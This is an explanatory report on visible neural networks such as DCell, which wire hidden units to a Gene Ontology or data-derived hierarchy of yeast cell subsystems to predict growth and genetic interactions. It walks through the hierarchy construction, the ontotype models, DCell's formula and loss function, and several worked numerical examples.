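# Visible neural networks whose hidden units stand for the components of a cell

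## Cells, genes and neural networks with labelled units

A visible neural network is a machine-learning model whose internal units stand for parts of a living cell. Its designers start from a chart of the cell in which genes belong to small working assemblies and small assemblies belong to larger ones. They give the network one group of units for each assembly, with connections only where the chart has them. The model takes a list of altered genes as input and predicts a property of the whole cell, such as how fast it will grow. The best-known example is DCell, a model of a yeast cell that Ma, Yu and colleagues presented in *Using deep learning to model the hierarchical structure and function* (2018).

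Visible neural networks appeal to biologists because each prediction comes with a set of intermediate values for every named assembly, and these values might indicate why a cell grows poorly or why a tumour resists a drug. Whether they do depends on what the units compute after training, which can't be determined from their names alone.

### The parts of a cell

A gene is a stretch of DNA, and the genes discussed here carry instructions for making proteins. Proteins carry out most of a cell's functions, usually together with other molecules. Several molecules that bind together and function as a unit form a complex. The ribosome, for example, is a large complex of proteins and RNA that builds new proteins from genetic instructions. A pathway is a series of molecules that act one after another, each passing a signal or a chemical product to the next. Yeast cells, for instance, have a pathway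 that detects a pheromone from a potential mate and prepares the cell for mating. Organelles are larger compartments with their own functions, such as the nucleus, which holds the DNA, or the mitochondrion, which supplies energy.

These parts nest inside one another, and a small part can belong to two larger ones. For example, the complex that makes most of a cell's chemical fuel sits inside the mitochondrion and is also part of the longer process of respiration. This report uses "subsystem" for complexes, pathways, organelles and other named processes, and "hierarchy" for the chart that places genes in small subsystems and small subsystems in larger ones. DCell's hierarchy is based on the Gene Ontology, a curated database of what genes do and where their products act, while some other visible neural networks use a catalogue of pathways such as Reactome.

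### Deleting genes and measuring colonies

A cell's genotype is the set of genes it carries, here chiefly which ones are missing or altered. Its phenotype is any measurable trait that results. Biologists have linked the two most thoroughly in budding yeast, the single-celled fungus used in baking and brewing. More than two decades ago, a consortium of laboratories replaced each predicted yeast gene in turn with a marker for antibiotic resistance. Yeung, Sahin and Andrews (2022) review the results in *Phenomics approaches to understand genetic networks and gene function in yeast*. A yeast cell with a single set of chromosomes can survive without any one of around 5,000 genes, while about 1,000 others are essential.

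The usual phenotype is growth, because it is cheap to measure on a large scale. A robot prints thousands of strains in a grid on agar plates, a camera photographs the plates after a fixed time, and software measures the area of each colony. A strain's position in the grid identifies its genotype. Growth is a coarse measure, though. Yeung and colleagues report that about 80% of the deletion strains grow within 5% of the normal rate, so deleting a single gene usually has little effect on colony size. Cells have backups for lost genes, and researchers have to delete two genes at once to reveal them.

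In *A strategy for extracting and analyzing large-scale quantitative epistatic interaction data*, Collins, Schuldiner and colleagues (2006) describe how this works in practice. They crossed a "query" strain, whose deletion was marked by resistance to one antibiotic, with a library of 384 test strains whose alterations were marked by resistance to another. Only offspring with both alterations survive on a plate containing both drugs. The team measured each double mutant's colony six times and corrected for differences between plates. Such data need heavy cleaning. About 11% of the strains in the original libraries were the wrong strain, and the team removed or rebuilt them.

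### Genetic interactions

Two deletions interact when their joint effect differs from what the separate effects would lead one to expect. Write W for growth relative to an unaltered strain, so that 1 is normal and 0 is death. Collins and colleagues give the standard definition:

ε = W(ab) − W(a) × W(b)

Suppose a strain without gene A grows at 0.9 times the normal rate and a strain without gene B at 0.8 times. If the effects of the two losses were independent, the double mutant, which lacks both genes, would grow at 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 times the normal rate. Suppose it grows at only 0.5 times. The genetic interaction is the measured rate minus the expected rate, or 0.5 − 0.72 = −0.22.

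A negative value often means that each gene compensates for the loss of the other. In the extreme case, two deletions that are harmless alone kill the cell together. A positive value means the double mutant grows better than expected. Two members of one complex are the standard example, because the first deletion already disables the complex and the second does no further harm. If each deletion alone gives a growth of 0.8 and both together still give 0.8, the interaction is 0.8 − 0.64 = +0.16. Collins and colleagues point out that the sign is easy to misread, because a double mutant can be sicker than either single mutant without any negative interaction. If the single mutants grow at 0.9 and 0.8, the expected growth is 0.72, so a double mutant at 0.75 grows worse than both but still scores +0.03.

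The product in the formula is a convention. *TheCellMap.org*, the paper on a public database of yeast interactions, describes it as the typical choice, while *Using genetic buffering relationships identified in fission yeast to reveal susceptibilities* lists three alternatives. The first assumes that the double mutant will grow as well as the sicker of the single mutants, which would change the −0.22 above to −0.30. The second adds the two growth deficits and gives −0.20. The third, a logarithmic formula, gives almost the same result as the product. A strong interaction remains when the convention changes, but a weak one can switch sign. For example, at a double-mutant growth of 0.71, the product rule gives −0.01 and the additive rule gives +0.01.

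Yeast geneticists have tested nearly every pair of genes. Yeung and colleagues count about 18 million pairs, with roughly 550,000 negative and 350,000 positive interactions. *mSphere of Influence*, a commentary on the same network, gives about 23 million pairs. Six thousand genes make just under 18 million distinct pairs, so the larger figure presumably counts some more than once. Interactions are rare on either count. A model that predicted "no interaction" for every pair would be right about 95% of the time, so high accuracy alone doesn't show that a model of yeast growth can predict interactions.

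### Units, weights and training

An artificial neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers in it. For the yeast problem, the input layer could have one unit per gene, set to 1 if the gene is missing and 0 if it is present. The output layer could have a single unit whose value is the predicted growth. One or more hidden layers lie between them, and a "deep" network has several. Each hidden unit multiplies each value it receives by a separate number, the weight of that connection. It then adds up the results and a constant, and passes the total through a fixed curve called the activation function. One common curve is the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−x), which converts any total to a number between 0 and 1.

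Suppose a hidden unit has a constant of 1, a weight of −2 for the deletion of gene A and a weight of −3 for the deletion of gene B. With both genes present, the total is 1 and the unit's value is 0.73. Without A, the total falls to −1 and the value to 0.27. The value is 0.12 without B and 0.02 without both. Losing B therefore lowers the value by 0.61 when A is present but by only 0.25 when A is already gone. The curve that converts the total into the value produces this dependence. Without it, any stack of layers would reduce to one weighted sum, in which a deletion has the same effect whatever else is missing.

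Training sets the weights. They start as small random numbers, so the first predictions are worthless. A program compares each prediction with the measured growth, then works backwards through the layers to find whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce the error. This step is called back-propagation. The program then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error and repeats the process over the whole data set, usually many times.

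This procedure does not specify what a hidden unit should stand for. In the basic setup, the data contain target values only for the output, so any arrangement of hidden units that produces good outputs will do. In an ordinary network, each unit connects to every unit in the neighbouring layers, so swapping two hidden units in the same layer, along with their weights, leaves every prediction unchanged. A unit's place in the layer therefore has no meaning, and retraining from different random numbers may divide the work among the units differently. Chen and Lu (2018), in *Making deep learning models transparent*, acknowledge that researchers generally do not know what these units encode. This is why a model that predicts well without showing how is called a "black box".

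### Fixing the names in advance

The designers of a visible neural network remove most of those connections before training starts. For example, they reserve a group of hidden units for the ribosome and let those units receive values only from the genes and smaller subsystems that the hierarchy places inside the ribosome. The units send their values only to the larger subsystems that contain the ribosome. *Knowledge-Informed Machine Learning for Cancer Diagnosis and Prognosis* explains that software can do this in one extra step, by multiplying the table of weights by a mask that sets every unwanted connection to zero. Training then proceeds much as before. For any genotype, one can read the values of the ribosome's units, which make up its subsystem state, and compare them with the values for an unaltered cell.

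Deleting a gene outside the ribosome's branch of the hierarchy cannot change the state of the ribosome's units, because no path in the wiring leads from that gene to them. In an ordinary network, every gene can affect every hidden unit.

The name "visible neural networks" came from Trey Ideker's laboratory at the University of California San Diego. Ma and colleagues used it in the DCell paper of March 2018. Three months later, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2018) made the general case for the approach in a short commentary, *Visible Machine Learning for Biomedicine*. They argued that experimental biology should guide the structure of the model, because medical data are extremely heterogeneous and the usual models give no mechanistic insight into their predictions. The Ideker Lab credits both papers with the concept and explains "visible" as the opposite of "black box". Ideker himself was worried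 about trust. In *How a Yeast Cell Helps Crack Open the 'Black Box'* (2018), UC San Diego's press release for DCell, he gave the example of systems that flag a person as a suicide risk from online behaviour while nobody knows how they reached that conclusion.

The idea is a little older than DCell. *Biology‐informed neural networks learn nonlinear representations from omics data* traces it to earlier work by Lin and colleagues, who used biologically sparse networks to compress measurements of gene activity in single cells. The name "visible neural network" is not standard either. *Visible neural networks for multi-omics integration*, a critical review, finds "knowledge-primed", "knowledge-guided" and "biologically informed" networks used for much the same thing, and says that the variety of names makes the literature hard to search. The word "visible" can also mislead, because in an older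 usage it refers to the input layer of any network, whose values the experimenter observes.

### Finding the names afterwards

The other way to get labelled units is to train an ordinary network and then look for meaning in its units. Researchers who work on images do this by covering part of a picture and seeing how the output changes, or by displaying the patterns to which a unit responds. Chen and Lu doubt that this approach carries over easily to biology. A person can recognise an eye or a wheel in such a display, but would not recognise anything in a pattern across two thousand genes.

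Researchers can still compare the units with a catalogue of known biology. *Learning a hierarchical representation of the yeast transcriptomic machinery* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2016) did so two years before DCell. Its network was an autoencoder, which learns to reproduce its own input from a more compact internal code rather than to predict a phenotype. The input came from more than 1,600 yeast experiments, each recording which of 2,228 genes had changed their activity at least threefold. The team expected the first hidden layer to represent transcription factors, the proteins that switch genes on and off. They gave it 214 units, partly because yeast has around 200 well-characterised factors, and added a penalty that kept only about a tenth of the units active at a time.

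After training, they took the genes with the strongest weights to each unit and tested whether these genes overlapped with each transcription factor's known targets more than expected by chance. Units and transcription factors matched almost one-to-one. Some exceptions made sense. For example, one unit matched both MSN2 and MSN4, related factors that work as a pair in the stress response. A simpler method with a single layer of 214 factors mixed several regulators in each factor.

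Chen and colleagues have weaker evidence for whole pathways. They looked for units whose state tracked the deletion of genes in the pheromone pathway and reported two, with p-values of 0.00002 and 0.04. The second is above their own threshold of 0.01, and one would expect about eight of the 214 units in the layer to have a p-value that low by chance.

That kind of scrutiny is possible because a unit in the autoencoder gets a label only if it passes a test. A ribosome unit in a visible neural network has its label while its weights are still random, and keeps it however training turns out. Every subsystem in the model therefore has a name, including those that a search after training might have failed to match to a unit, but any test of what a unit computes has to be done separately.

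## Where the hierarchy of cell components comes from

Designers of visible neural networks either take the hierarchy of cell components from a database that biologists have compiled from the literature, or use a program to infer it from measurements of how genes and proteins relate to one another. Every subsystem in a database already has a name, whereas the program returns unnamed groups of genes that someone then has to match with known components.

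### Curated databases

The Gene Ontology (GO) consists of terms, relations and annotations. A term is an entry with a name and a definition, such as "small ribosomal subunit". Relations connect terms, so the small ribosomal subunit is "part of" the ribosome, and DNA repair "is a" DNA metabolic process. An annotation assigns a gene to a term and includes a code for the kind of evidence, such as an experiment or a resemblance to a known gene. The terms fall into three branches: cellular components, biological processes and molecular functions. Because a term can have several parents, each branch is a graph without loops rather than a tree. In *A gene ontology inferred from molecular networks*, Dutkowski, Kramer and colleagues (2013) counted 34,765 terms and 64,635 relations in GO, with annotations for genes from more than 80 species.

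Reactome, the other common source, describes mainly human biology. Its basic entry is a reaction, which can be binding or transport between compartments as well as chemical conversion. Curators group connected reactions into pathways and pathways into broader ones, up to headings such as "Metabolism" or "Immune System". The signalling cascades of the Toll-like receptors, for instance, come under "Innate Immune System", which comes under "Immune System". Networks wired with Reactome typically use only this nesting and the list of genes in each pathway, and leave out the order of the reactions, which is most of what makes something a pathway.

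### From database to wiring diagram

GO needs a lot of pruning before it can serve as the hierarchy for a yeast model. Yu, Kramer and colleagues prepared it for a model of yeast growth in *Translation of Genotype to Phenotype by a Hierarchy of Cell Subsystems* (2016), two years before DCell, following a procedure that Dutkowski and colleagues had developed.

They kept all three branches and joined them under an artificial root, so that every path ends there. Dutkowski and colleagues had used four types of relation: "is a", "part of", "has part" and "regulates". A side effect of including "regulates" is that a gene that only controls a process from outside counts as a member of it.

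Next, annotations have to pass up to broader terms. Curators usually attach a gene to the most specific term that the evidence supports, and its membership of broader terms follows from the relations between terms. For example, the gene KIP1 encodes a part of the kinesin complex, a motor that moves along the cell's internal fibres, so it also belongs to "microtubule-associated complex" and, further up, to "cytoskeleton".

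Most of GO describes things that yeast doesn't have, so the team removed every term without a yeast gene. They also removed redundant terms. If a parent contains the same yeast genes as its child, it adds a layer to the hierarchy but no information, and the more specific child can replace it. About 5,100 terms remained. Designers of neural networks often also set a minimum number of genes per term, since every term adds weights to train.

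Yu and colleagues also removed GO annotations that curators had made after seeing a genetic interaction between two genes and concluding that they work together. A model that uses such annotations to predict genetic interactions would partly be predicting its own input.

### Inferring a hierarchy from data

Dutkowski and colleagues asked whether a program could build something like GO without using the literature. They built the network-extracted ontology (NeXO) from four yeast networks. Each network links two genes if they score high enough on one measure of relatedness: physical contact between their proteins, similar genetic interactions, similar activity across experiments, or a pooled score from a resource called YeastNet.

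The program joins genes into groups and groups into larger groups, two at a time, and searches for the tree that makes the observed links most probable. A join scores well if nearly all or nearly none of the pairs with one gene in each group are linked. In the resulting tree, every group has exactly two children and at most one parent, which is too rigid for a cell. The program then removes groups that do not improve the fit, which leaves some parents with three or more children. Finally, it gives a group a second parent where the data support one. Among other conditions, at least 30% of the possible links between the group and its new parent must exist.

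NeXO has 4,123 terms and 5,766 relations. It recovers 58% of the cellular components in GO but only about a quarter of the processes and functions, presumably because the parts of a physical structure are easier to detect in such networks. For the proteasome, the complex that breaks down unwanted proteins, NeXO contains the core and the regulatory particle, and within them the four known subassemblies. However, only 33% of NeXO's terms correspond to anything in GO.

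The unmatched terms could be discoveries or noise. To find out, the team measured genetic interactions for 73 genes that NeXO placed in or near the Golgi apparatus, which sorts the cell's proteins. One new term paired two little-known genes, NNF2 and YEL043W. Their interactions with 741 other genes had a correlation of 0.84, compared with 0.02 for random pairs. This check was only partly independent, because similarity of genetic interactions was also one of NeXO's four inputs. Better evidence came from GO, whose editors added several of the relations that NeXO had found.

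*Inferring gene ontologies from pairwise similarity data* (Kramer, Dutkowski and colleagues, 2014) introduced CliXO, short for Clique Extracted Ontology, as the successor to NeXO's method. CliXO is designed to find overlapping groups of genes directly. It starts from a table with a similarity score for every pair of genes and links two genes if their score reaches a threshold. It then looks for maximal cliques, which are sets of genes that are all linked to each other and to which no further gene can be added. CliXO lowers the threshold step by step and records the maximal cliques that appear.

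In an example with four genes, A, B, C and D, the similarity is 0.9 for B and C, 0.7 for A with either B or C, 0.5 for D with either B or C, and 0.1 for A and D.

| Threshold for a link | Maximal cliques |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | {B, C} |
| 0.7 | {A, B, C} |
| 0.5 | {A, B, C} and {B, C, D} |
| 0.1 | {A, B, C, D} |

The pair {B, C} is part of two groups of three, {A, B, C} and {B, C, D}, and both are part of the group of four. Ordinary clustering would join B with C, then add A, then D, so it would never produce {B, C, D}.

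Real scores are noisy, so CliXO has two settings. Park, Hescott and Slonim (2017) explain in *Towards a more molecular taxonomy of disease* that α is the amount of noise the program tolerates in forming cliques, and β allows for missing data. They found that α had the larger effect and recommend tuning it to the data. *Identifying Candida albicans Gene Networks Involved in Pathogenicity* applies CliXO to a disease-causing yeast. There, raising α from 0.01 to 0.02 produced a hierarchy whose groups had an average similarity of 0.66 to the original ones, where 1 is a perfect match. The paper describes the two hierarchies as similar, but if each were used to wire a neural network, many units would have noticeably different inputs.

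Kramer and colleagues tested CliXO by having it rebuild GO's branch of biological processes. Given similarities computed from GO itself, it recovered the branch with precision and recall above 99%, while the other methods stayed below 20%. With YeastNet data, its precision and recall fell to about 30%. The algorithm can evidently reconstruct a hierarchy when the similarities reflect one, so most of the shortfall must come from the data or from GO. GO can contribute because the test counts a real group as an error if no curator has recorded it.

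Groups found this way have serial numbers, such as CliXO7280. To name them, researchers align the new hierarchy with GO, pairing groups that contain similar genes and occupy similar positions. The match need not be close, and Dutkowski and colleagues accepted alignment scores as low as 0.1 for large groups. They chose this cut-off to keep the estimated share of chance matches below 10%. Even before the network is trained, a name borrowed through alignment therefore describes the new group more loosely than it describes the original GO term.

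Both kinds of hierarchy are now easy to obtain. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2019) released DDOT, software that runs CliXO and the alignment, and used it to build separate hierarchies for 652 diseases. DCell has a GO version and a CliXO version. NeST, a later hierarchy of protein assemblies in cancer, also comes from molecular data.

### Predicting growth from counts of deleted genes

Such a hierarchy describes the cell but predicts nothing by itself. Yu and colleagues had reason to think it could help with prediction, because genetic interactions are much more common among genes that share a GO term than among other genes. They used what they call an "ontotype" to turn the hierarchy into a model of growth without a neural network.

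The ontotype lists, for each term, the number of deleted genes that belong to it. Suppose a strain lacks KIP1 and a gene for dynactin, another complex that works along the cell's fibres. The count is 1 for the kinesin complex, 1 for dynactin, 2 for the microtubule-associated complex that contains both, and 0 for the ribosome. If the strain had lost two kinesin genes instead, the counts would be 2, 0, 2 and 0. The two strains have different counts for the small complexes but the same count for the larger complex that contains them.

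A random forest then learns to predict the genetic interaction score from these counts. A random forest is a collection of decision trees, each of which predicts a score by applying a series of tests, such as whether a given term has lost more than one gene. The trees differ because each is built from a random sample of the data, and the forest averages their predictions. The forest can use whichever level of the hierarchy predicts best.

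The model was trained on the scores of about 3 million double mutants. With GO as its hierarchy, its predictions for mutants held back from training had a correlation of 0.35 with the measured scores. The correlation fell to 0.04 with a randomised version of GO, but was 0.32 with a version of NeXO rebuilt without genetic interaction data. For comparison, repeated laboratory measurements of the same mutants correlate at 0.67. The model also did better than a black-box learner, a simulation of yeast metabolism, and a method that copies the phenotypes of a gene's neighbours in a network. It still did better in a harder test, in which the test and training strains had no deleted genes in common.

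Yu and colleagues mainly credit the hierarchy, citing a "flat" version of GO that did substantially worse with the same learner. But that version reduces each pair of genes to a single similarity score, which discards both the nesting and the terms the genes belong to, so the comparison doesn't show which omission made the results worse. Stronger evidence is that accuracy fell when they removed either the small terms or the large ones.

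They then measured 1,218 double deletions of DNA repair genes and 1,600 of genes for the nuclear lumen, the interior of the nucleus, in the laboratory. The model had already done unusually well in these areas, with a correlation of 0.61. The paper's introduction mentions 2,503 previously untested double deletions, but according to the results section, 1,345 of the mutants already had a score from the earlier screen, so fewer than 1,500 can have been new. A model trained without any of the remeasured mutants still predicted their interactions well. More surprisingly, the full model agreed better with the new measurements than the old measurements of the same mutants did. A model trained on many related strains can average out some of the noise in each one, so the correlation of 0.67 between repeated measurements is not a strict ceiling on the model's performance.

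The counts also apply to strains with more than two deletions. An earlier experiment had shown that yeast grows poorly without CAC1 and any one gene of the HIR complex, both of which help to package DNA, and that deleting a third gene, ASF1, removes the interaction. The model predicted both results, although it was trained only on double mutants. The HIR genes and ASF1 belong to the same term, and CAC1 belongs elsewhere in the same broader process. When CAC1 is deleted, the model predicts poor growth if one gene is missing from the shared term, but its prediction returns to neutral if two are missing. This is a single case, and the team suspects that the cells were already so sick that a further loss made no measurable difference.

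Each entry in the ontotype is the number of missing genes in the named term, so its meaning is fixed. The count is crude, because losing a vital part of a complex counts the same as losing a dispensable one. Yu and colleagues suggested replacing it with a function suited to each term. A visible neural network learns that function in training, but the function's output is no longer guaranteed to mean what the term's label implies.

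### Natural variation instead of deletions

Most genetic differences between organisms of one species are small changes in genes rather than deletions of whole genes. Tanaka, Kreisberg and Ideker (2021), in *Genetic dissection of complex traits using hierarchical biological knowledge*, applied the ontotype to about 1,000 yeast isolates from natural populations. Other researchers had already measured the isolates' growth under 36 conditions. A gene counted as altered if it had at least one mutation that changed its protein, and each term's value was again its number of altered genes. They used a variant of the random forest that corrects for kinship among the isolates.

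The hierarchy did not improve the predictions. Models given the individual mutations or the altered genes were about as accurate as those given the ontotype. A fully connected neural network given the ontotype did about as well as the random forest. The benefit of the ontotype was a shorter and more specific list of subsystems to investigate. The team selected 29 genetic variants from the top-ranked subsystems. Together, these variants account for about 17% of the variation in the traits, compared with less than 3% for the variants that a standard gene-by-gene analysis had identified.

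Separate data supported some of the leads. For growth in copper, the model gave a high rank to the regulation of transport from the endoplasmic reticulum to the Golgi, which nobody had connected with copper tolerance in yeast. Strains with a single gene deleted from that subsystem were more sensitive to copper. With a CliXO hierarchy in place of GO, the model also pointed to a pair of genes needed to build peroxisomes, small compartments that break down fats. The closest GO terms contained many more genes, which may have diluted the signal.

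Counting mutations doesn't distinguish those that strengthen a protein from those that destroy it. Results with the drug hydroxyurea exposed this weakness. Isolates with more mutations in glycine metabolism grew better in the drug, whereas deleting single genes of that subsystem tended to make yeast grow worse. Tanaka and colleagues suggest that the natural mutations may increase the genes' activity.

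### Gaps, bias and revisions

Any model that takes its structure from GO inherits GO's gaps. A gene without an annotation is not connected to the network, so deleting it cannot affect the prediction. A gene with few annotations is connected only through broad terms, which provide little information about it. Yu and colleagues found that their GO model was far less accurate for such genes. NeXO did better on many of them, because a gene can appear in protein or activity data before anyone has studied it.

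GO has more gaps where researchers have done less work. Curators can only record what researchers have published, so popular processes have more terms and finer subdivisions. In a neural network wired from GO, these processes get more units than equally important but neglected ones. Training data can also be missing for some terms. In the screen that Yu and colleagues used, no strain lacked any gene from 783 of the GO terms. A network trained on those data would still have labelled units for these terms, but no examples from which to learn how the units should respond when those genes are deleted.

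GO and Reactome are also static. *Transformation of High-Throughput Data into Hierarchical Cellular Models Enables Biological Prediction*, a thesis on inferred hierarchies, notes that GO exists in one generic form per organism. A liver cell and a neuron use different sets of proteins, and a tumour may have rewired a pathway, but a network built from the generic hierarchy has the same connections for all of them. One can instead build a hierarchy from data on a single cell type or disease, as the DDOT team did, if enough data exist.

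Finally, the databases change. Tanaka and colleagues used GO files from December 2011 for a paper that appeared in 2021. This kept their hierarchy the same as in the earlier ontotype study but left out almost ten years of curation. An update can also change what a term covers without changing its name. After the NeXO study, GO's editors placed the CMG complex, which unwinds DNA for copying, under the existing term "DNA replication preinitiation complex". The units for that term therefore receive input from the units for the CMG complex only in a network wired from the newer files.

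## Wiring and training DCell, the yeast model

DCell keeps the ontotype's basic plan but replaces each term's count of missing genes with a function the network learns from data. The version that Ma and colleagues wired from GO in 2018 has 2,526 subsystems, about half the number of terms that Yu and colleagues kept for the ontotype.

### From deleted genes to predicted growth

The input is a vector, an ordered list of numbers, with a 1 for each missing gene and a 0 for each intact one. Each gene's entry goes to the subsystems directly attached to that gene in the hierarchy.

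Values pass only from child subsystems to their parents, and every unit in a child connects to every unit in each of its parents. Because a subsystem can have several parents, the effect of one gene deletion can reach the root by many routes. A weighted sum of the root's unit values gives a single number, the predicted growth.

Ma and colleagues gave each subsystem between 20 and 1,075 units. Their reason was that a cell component often has several functions, and a single number could not describe its condition. The size of a group depends on how many genes the subsystem contains, including those in its children:

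number of units = max(20, ⌈0.3 × number of genes⌉)

The half-brackets mean "round up". A subsystem with 66 genes or fewer gets the minimum of 20 units, and one with 200 genes gets 60. By this rule, the largest group must belong to a subsystem with about 3,580 genes.

Twenty units is more than a small complex needs. Suppose a complex has six genes and no children. A strain with at most two deletions can have all six genes, lack one of them (six possibilities) or lack two (fifteen possibilities), so the complex's units receive only 22 different inputs in the whole data set. Far fewer than 20 units can distinguish 22 inputs, so many different weight settings would serve the rest of the network equally well.

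Both versions of the network have 12 layers. Ma and colleagues count 43,721 units in the GO version and 22,167 in the CliXO version. The GO total is hard to reconcile with the rest of the description, because 2,526 groups of at least 20 units would add up to at least 50,520.

### The calculation inside a subsystem

Every subsystem t performs the same three steps, with its own weights:

O(t) = BatchNorm( tanh( W(t) · I(t) + b(t) ) )

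I(t) is the input, a list of the states of all the children and the entries for the directly attached genes. W(t) is a table of weights with a row for each unit in the subsystem and a column for each entry in I(t). b(t) holds one constant per unit. The result, O(t), is the subsystem state.

For example, a subsystem with 100 genes has 30 units. If it has two children with 20 units each and ten genes of its own, it receives 50 inputs, so training must set 30 × 50 = 1,500 weights and 30 constants. If the same 30 units received values from 1,000 subsystems of 20 units each, they would need 600,000 weights. Limiting each subsystem's inputs to its children and its own genes is the main reason DCell needs fewer weights than a fully connected network.

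The second step passes each total through the hyperbolic tangent, or tanh. This curve has the same S-shape as the logistic function but runs from −1 to 1. It is steep in the middle and almost flat at both ends, so a change in the total affects the output most when the total is near zero.

The third step, batch normalisation, puts the values of different units on a common scale. During training, the program processes the strains in batches. For each unit, it computes the average and standard deviation of the unit's values over the batch, subtracts the average from each value and divides by the standard deviation. It then multiplies the result by one learned number and adds another. Without a step like this, units with large values would dominate the layers above them and training would become unstable. After training, the program uses stored averages, so it can make a prediction for a single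 strain.

With deletion data, the size of a normalised value depends partly on how rare the relevant deletions are in the training data, although the learned adjustment can undo some of this. Suppose a batch has 10,000 strains, of which ten lack a gene from some complex, and the unit for that complex has the value 0.76 in the intact strains and −0.76 in the other ten. Its standard deviation over the batch is about 0.05. After normalisation, and before the learned adjustment, the value is 0.03 for the intact strains and −31.6 for the ten. If 1,000 strains had lacked a gene from the complex, the same two starting values would have become 0.33 and −3.

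*A deep learning model of tumor cell architecture elucidates response and resistance* presents NeST-VNN, a later network for predicting how tumours respond to drugs. NeST-VNN reuses the yeast model's formula, applying the same three steps to its input genes.

### A forward pass by hand

A forward pass computes one prediction from one input. A toy network with four genes, two subsystems and a root, and one unit in each, is small enough to work through on paper. Genes A and B belong to subsystem 1, and genes C and D belong to subsystem 2. The example uses invented weights and omits batch normalisation. Each letter equals 1 if the gene is missing and 0 if it is present.

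- Subsystem 1: S₁ = tanh(1 − 2A − 2B)
- Subsystem 2: S₂ = tanh(1 − 2C − 0.5D)
- Root: R = tanh(S₁ + S₂ + 0.5)
- Predicted growth = 0.52 + 0.5R

In an unaltered cell, all four letters are 0. Both subsystems have the state tanh(1) = 0.76. The root's total is 0.76 + 0.76 + 0.5 = 2.02, its state is tanh(2.02) = 0.97, and the predicted growth is 0.52 + 0.48 = 1.00.

Deleting gene A lowers the total in subsystem 1 to 1 − 2 = −1 and its state to −0.76. Subsystem 2 doesn't change. The root's total is then −0.76 + 0.76 + 0.5 = 0.5, its state is 0.46, and the predicted growth is 0.75. Deleting B or C alone also gives 0.75, since both have the same weight as A.

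| Missing genes | S₁ | S₂ | R | Predicted growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| A | −0.76 | 0.76 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| D | 0.76 | 0.46 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| A and B | −1.00 | 0.76 | 0.26 | 0.65 |
| A and C | −0.76 | −0.76 | −0.77 | 0.13 |

If the deletions acted independently, losing both A and B would give a growth of 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.56. The network predicts 0.65, a genetic interaction of +0.09. The first deletion has already pushed subsystem 1 onto the flat part of the curve, so the second makes little difference. Biologists expect this pattern from two members of one complex.

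Expected growth after losing both A and C is also 0.56, but the network predicts 0.13, an interaction of −0.43. Here the root produces the effect. In an unaltered cell, its total is high enough to stay fairly high after the loss of one subsystem, but losing both takes it down the steep part of the curve, so the two subsystems behave as backups for each other.

Neither subsystem's state reflects this second interaction. S₁ is −0.76 whether or not C is also missing, because no connection leads from C to subsystem 1. In any network wired like DCell, two deletions can combine only in a subsystem that contains both genes. This can happen near the bottom of the hierarchy if the genes belong to the same small complex, but only at the root or just below it if they have nothing in common.

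The row for gene D shows an advantage of DCell over the ontotype, whose counts would treat genes C and D alike. DCell can give the two genes different weights, so it can learn that one of them is nearly dispensable.

The sign of a state means nothing by itself. Reversing the signs of the constant and both weights in subsystem 1, and of its weight at the root, changes S₁ to −0.76 in a healthy cell and 0.76 in a cell without A, but leaves every prediction the same. Interpreting a state therefore requires comparing it with the state of an unaltered cell in the same trained network.

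### The loss function

Training adjusts the weights to reduce a number called the loss, which measures how far the predictions are from the data. DCell's loss includes the error at the root, but it also includes an error for every other subsystem. Ma and colleagues gave each subsystem a readout of its own, a weighted sum that converts its state directly into a prediction of the phenotype. With N strains, the loss is:

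L = (1/N) Σᵢ [ (ŷᵢ(root) − yᵢ)² + α Σₜ (ŷᵢ(t) − yᵢ)² ] + λ‖W‖

Here yᵢ is the measured phenotype of strain i, ŷᵢ(root) is the prediction at the root, and ŷᵢ(t) is the prediction from the readout of subsystem t. The inner sum covers all subsystems except the root, and α is 0.3. The last term penalises large weights with strength λ, which makes the network less likely to fit noise in individual measurements.

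The extra readouts help the small subsystems learn by giving their units an error signal from one step away. A unit at the bottom of the hierarchy may be a dozen steps from the root, and the root's error signal tends to shrink during back-propagation as it passes through the flat parts of successive tanh curves.

But these readouts also strongly influence what the states represent. Each of the 2,525 subsystems has a readout with a weight of 0.3, so together they have about 758 times the weight of the root. That figure overstates their influence on any one strain, because only the readouts of subsystems that have lost a gene matter. A double deletion leaves most subsystems untouched, and their readouts give the same values as for an unaltered cell.

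In the toy network, suppose the strain without A and C has a measured growth of 0.20, and each subsystem has the readout 0.7 + 0.3 × state. The root predicts 0.13, with a squared error of 0.004, and each subsystem predicts 0.47, with a squared error of 0.074. The loss for this strain is 0.004 + 0.3 × (0.074 + 0.074), or about 0.049, and more than 90% of it comes from the two subsystems.

Subsystem 1 has the same state in a strain without A as in a strain without A and C, so no change to it could remove its share of the error in every strain. At best, its readout predicts the average growth of all training strains that lack A but not B. Training therefore pushes each subsystem's state towards a summary of how much growth the cell loses, on average, when that subsystem is damaged. States correlate with growth partly because a stronger correlation lowers the loss. RLIPP, the importance score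 that Ma and colleagues use, is built on such correlations.

### Training data and accuracy in 2018

Ma and colleagues trained DCell on several million yeast strains, each with one or two genes deleted, using data from earlier robotic screens. *Technologies for whole‐cell modeling*, a review of computer models of entire cells, reports 23 million measurements and 2,527 subsystems. The 23 million figure probably covers the whole screening programme rather than just the training set, and the 2,527 may include the root of the hierarchy.

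The network can learn to predict either growth or the genetic interaction score. The two are closely related, but the interaction score is much harder to predict.

A model could predict the growth of each double mutant by multiplying the growth values of the two single mutants. It would predict growth well for most pairs, since few of them interact, but it would never predict an interaction. DCell has many examples from which to learn the effects of single genes. If five million double mutants drew evenly on 5,000 genes, each gene would be missing from 2,000 of them.

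Small errors in predicted growth also become large relative errors in the interaction score. If a pair has an expected growth of 0.72 and a measured growth of 0.50, its interaction is −0.22. A model that predicts a growth of 0.60 is off by only 0.10, but the interaction it implies is −0.12, little more than half the true value.

In the 2018 paper, Ma and colleagues report that DCell simulates growth nearly as accurately as laboratory observations. This standard is demanding because repeated measurements of a strain contain only experimental noise, while a model can also be wrong about the biology. It is also lenient, because colony sizes are noisy and most strains grow at close to the normal rate, so much of the small variation among strains may not reappear when they are measured again. The claim also concerns growth, where single-gene effects account for much of the variation.

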